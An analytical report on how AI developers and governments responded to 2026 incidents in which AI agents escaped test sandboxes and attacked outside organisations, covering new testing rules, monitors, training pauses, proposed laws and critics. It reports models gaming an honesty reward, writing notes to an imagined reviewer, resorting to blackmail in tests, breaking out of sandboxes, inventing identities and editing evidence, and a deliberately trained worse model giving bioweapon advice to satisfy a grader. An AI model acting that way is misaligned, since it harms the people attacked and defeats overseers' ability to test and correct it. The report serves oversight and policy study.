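In February 2026, while training Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive caveats. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training, returned to an earlier version of the model and changed the tasks.

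By spring, Anthropic was producing new training tasks faster than its systems could vet them. It also found that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide its real reasons. In April it froze all changes to the tasks for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them as faulty and returned those to use only after they were fixed. That month it also began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, because it judged that its exposure was growing faster than its defences.

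Staged experiments have influenced training too. After models resorted to blackmail in tests, Anthropic reported substantial progress in reducing the behaviour in those tests. Progress on new tests would be better evidence, since a model can learn to avoid blackmail in one familiar situation and still resort to it in others.

These cases are good evidence for the strategy, because Anthropic found a fault and acted on it before the July incidents. But they came from examining models the company was already building for other purposes, so they support measuring agents much more than building more autonomous ones to study. They also rest on Anthropic's own account, though the company is candid about what went wrong. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty tasks in training. The people doing the security work also overlooked evaluations, especially those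 run by partners, where the July incidents happened.

### New rules after July

After the incidents, Anthropic paused cyber tests of its unreleased models by outside organisations, and briefly paused its own. It admitted that it had relied largely on a single defence, the configuration of the test environment. When it resumed testing, it asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow new rules. Several of these rules correspond closely to things that had gone wrong.

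| What went wrong in the tests of 2026 | What the new rules require |
|---|---|
| A partner's test was connected to the internet by mistake | No internet access by default, and a check before every evaluation |
| The models had false information that they were offline | Limits phrased as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), because a claim about the environment may be untrue |
| Some tasks had no permitted solution | Confirmation that each task is solvable |
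| UK AISI had not told agents to leave outsiders alone | A statement of which targets and actions are allowed |
| Nobody was monitoring the UK AISI runs as they happened | Continuous monitoring that stops a run when it breaks the limits |

Testers should also have the model try to break out of its sandbox before the real test begins, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic built a monitor that blocks such attempts before they take effect and alerts a person. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that in October, after the milder cases involving government websites and the Philadelphia police, Anthropic also cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

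Anthropic also investigated the cause by deliberately making a worse model. It trained the model on 80 real training tasks that models had cheated on or could have cheated on. Another language model simulated the results of everything the new model did. The new model tried to break out of its simulated sandbox, attacked simulated companies and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building biological weapons. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the cyber simulations. Of the responses to the incidents, this experiment came closest to gain-of-function research. It gave Anthropic a practical reason to repair faulty tasks. The simulation kept the risk low, though someone could still misuse or steal the resulting model.

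OpenAI accepted an outside assessment by METR and paused training. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in late September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months. The second escape could mean that the first remedies had failed or that OpenAI had become better at noticing escapes, and the disclosure alone doesn't show which.

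### The waiting period

On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. Amodei opposes a complete pause.

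Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It also postponed its next model's pre-training (the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data) from November to January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has also paused general releases of new frontier models, but only until its filters against misuse improve. That pause is therefore little evidence that autonomy research has influenced the company.

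Amodei called the postponement "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model and estimated that it would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because Anthropic's research continues while the training run waits. He estimated that a 14-day wait, kept up throughout, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a 60-to-90-day wait by about two months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume that the wait applies to every improvement, however small.

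Amodei may be right about the commercial cost of six weeks even if Lifland is right that the delay adds little safety. A wait is more useful for studying agents than either figure suggests, because it would keep a new model out of the company's most sensitive work while researchers examine it. Fourteen days is a short time for that examination. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports METR's estimate that a full investigation of serious misbehaviour could take weeks or months.

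Critics doubt that companies should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that even Anthropic's best practice is badly inadequate, so the example it sets doesn't make up for speeding up the field. Lifland would prefer a pause and an international agreement, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years. The voluntary measures don't resolve these objections, because the company that adopted them can drop them.

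### Bills, a lawsuit and an inquiry

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills on frontier AI before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent testing organisations and set no binding federal safety standards.

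The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal as well as external deployment. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. But most of its measures would not start for 18 months. If agents' time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the rate Faisal reported, they would be 32 times as long by then, and a test written into the law today might be useless.

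California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the European Union's AI Act does not cover such tests because it exempts research. If they are right, the Act would apply to a finished product but not to the evaluation in which the harm occurred.

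| Response | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's rules for testers and its suspension of live web access | In force, voluntarily |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | In force, voluntarily, as an experiment |
| OpenAI's pauses in training | Temporary measures taken by the company |
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | A request, binding on nobody |
| Amodei's proposed law | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft |
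| MONITOR Act and revised FRONTIER Act | Proposed, not passed |
| White House deadline for AI developers to hire outside safety auditors | Set for December 31 |
| California's suit against OpenAI | Pending |
| European Commission's inquiries | Questions asked, formal investigations reportedly planned |

### What outside testers have to work with

Nearly all these plans assume that somebody competent will have time to test the models. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some outside testers now get days instead of weeks. They often share one connection to the model and reach its usage cap before they can finish a large test. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, says these problems arise because companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side".

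Good tests have also become expensive. A client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder cybersecurity test, built on serious software flaws that nobody had made public. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, said that such a flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One AI company suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead, which would have saved money but accepted the risk that the July incidents exposed.

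Testers may also be examining the wrong version of a model. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September that models used inside companies often lack the safeguards of public ones and may not have had much safety testing. He suspected that published evaluations had not represented how companies used the models. He did not tie this to a specific incident, and switching off filters to measure a model's full hacking ability is different from leaving them off in everyday work. But if he is right, a regulator could read an accurate test report and still misjudge the risk inside the company.

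Ritika Verma of the Institute for Security and Technology argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) that companies locked down their systems quickly after the summer, but that their ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace. The incidents give considerable support to her point about detection. OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic took about seven months to find the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6.

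The newer monitors that block actions as they happen are a partial answer, because they detect problems as well as contain them. But they work only where a company has installed them and only if people believe their alarms. Anthropic's reviewers, for example, wrongly cleared training tasks that had already set off an alarm.

### Did research or harm prompt the action?

Supporters of this research can cite the February rollback and the April freeze, while critics can cite precautions that companies did not take until July. In May, METR had described 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, including some escapes from test environments. Anthropic had described the two main faults behind its own incidents, motivated reasoning and recklessness, in earlier system cards, but it ran dangerous tests with one layer of protection until real organisations had been attacked.

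Timing alone is weak evidence of what caused a decision. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the original FRONTIER Act on July 23, two days after news broke that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A national framework usually takes longer than two days to draft, so the attack probably drew attention to the bill but didn't inspire it. Amodei's call for a slowdown also came after the incidents, but the first reason he gives in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) is how fast AI has been advancing since roughly the summer. He also denies that any incident caused Anthropic to postpone its next model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic faces regulators and new shareholders,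 which gives it an obvious reason to deny a connection, but no public evidence contradicts him.

The content of a response is better evidence of what prompted it than its date. Anthropic's rules for testers match the July failures almost item by item, so harm very probably prompted them. The waiting period matches Anthropic and METR's finding that AI was speeding up AI research, which they could measure without anyone being hurt. Research therefore seems to have prompted some of the measures about pace, while harm prompted most of those about containment. Earlier research still helped Anthropic recognise the containment faults and choose remedies.

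Comparing a company that tightened its tests after an accident with one that had read the same studies but had no accident would help show how much the research mattered. If the second company tightened its tests just as much, research would deserve more of the credit. If it changed nothing until it had an accident of its own, the case for studying agents early would be considerably weaker, because the company would have had the findings in time and not used them.

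### Whether safer tests are less realistic

Tighter containment makes some tests less realistic. Telling an agent to stay off the internet tests whether it obeys, but UK AISI learned how Mythos 5 behaves when nobody has thought to give that instruction. If a monitor ends a run at the first violation, researchers also can't see what the agent would have done next. In the UK AISI test, the later steps, which included inventing identities and editing evidence, were the most alarming.

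Testers can recover much of this in simulation, where they can leave out the instructions and let the run continue. The main drawback is that they can be less confident an agent would do the same to real people, though this matters less because the agents of 2026 were bad at telling simulation from reality.

Anthropic's rules allow a partner internet access if the two organisations decide that they can reliably detect and stop an agent that leaves its permitted targets. Better detection would therefore make tests safer and allow them to be more realistic.
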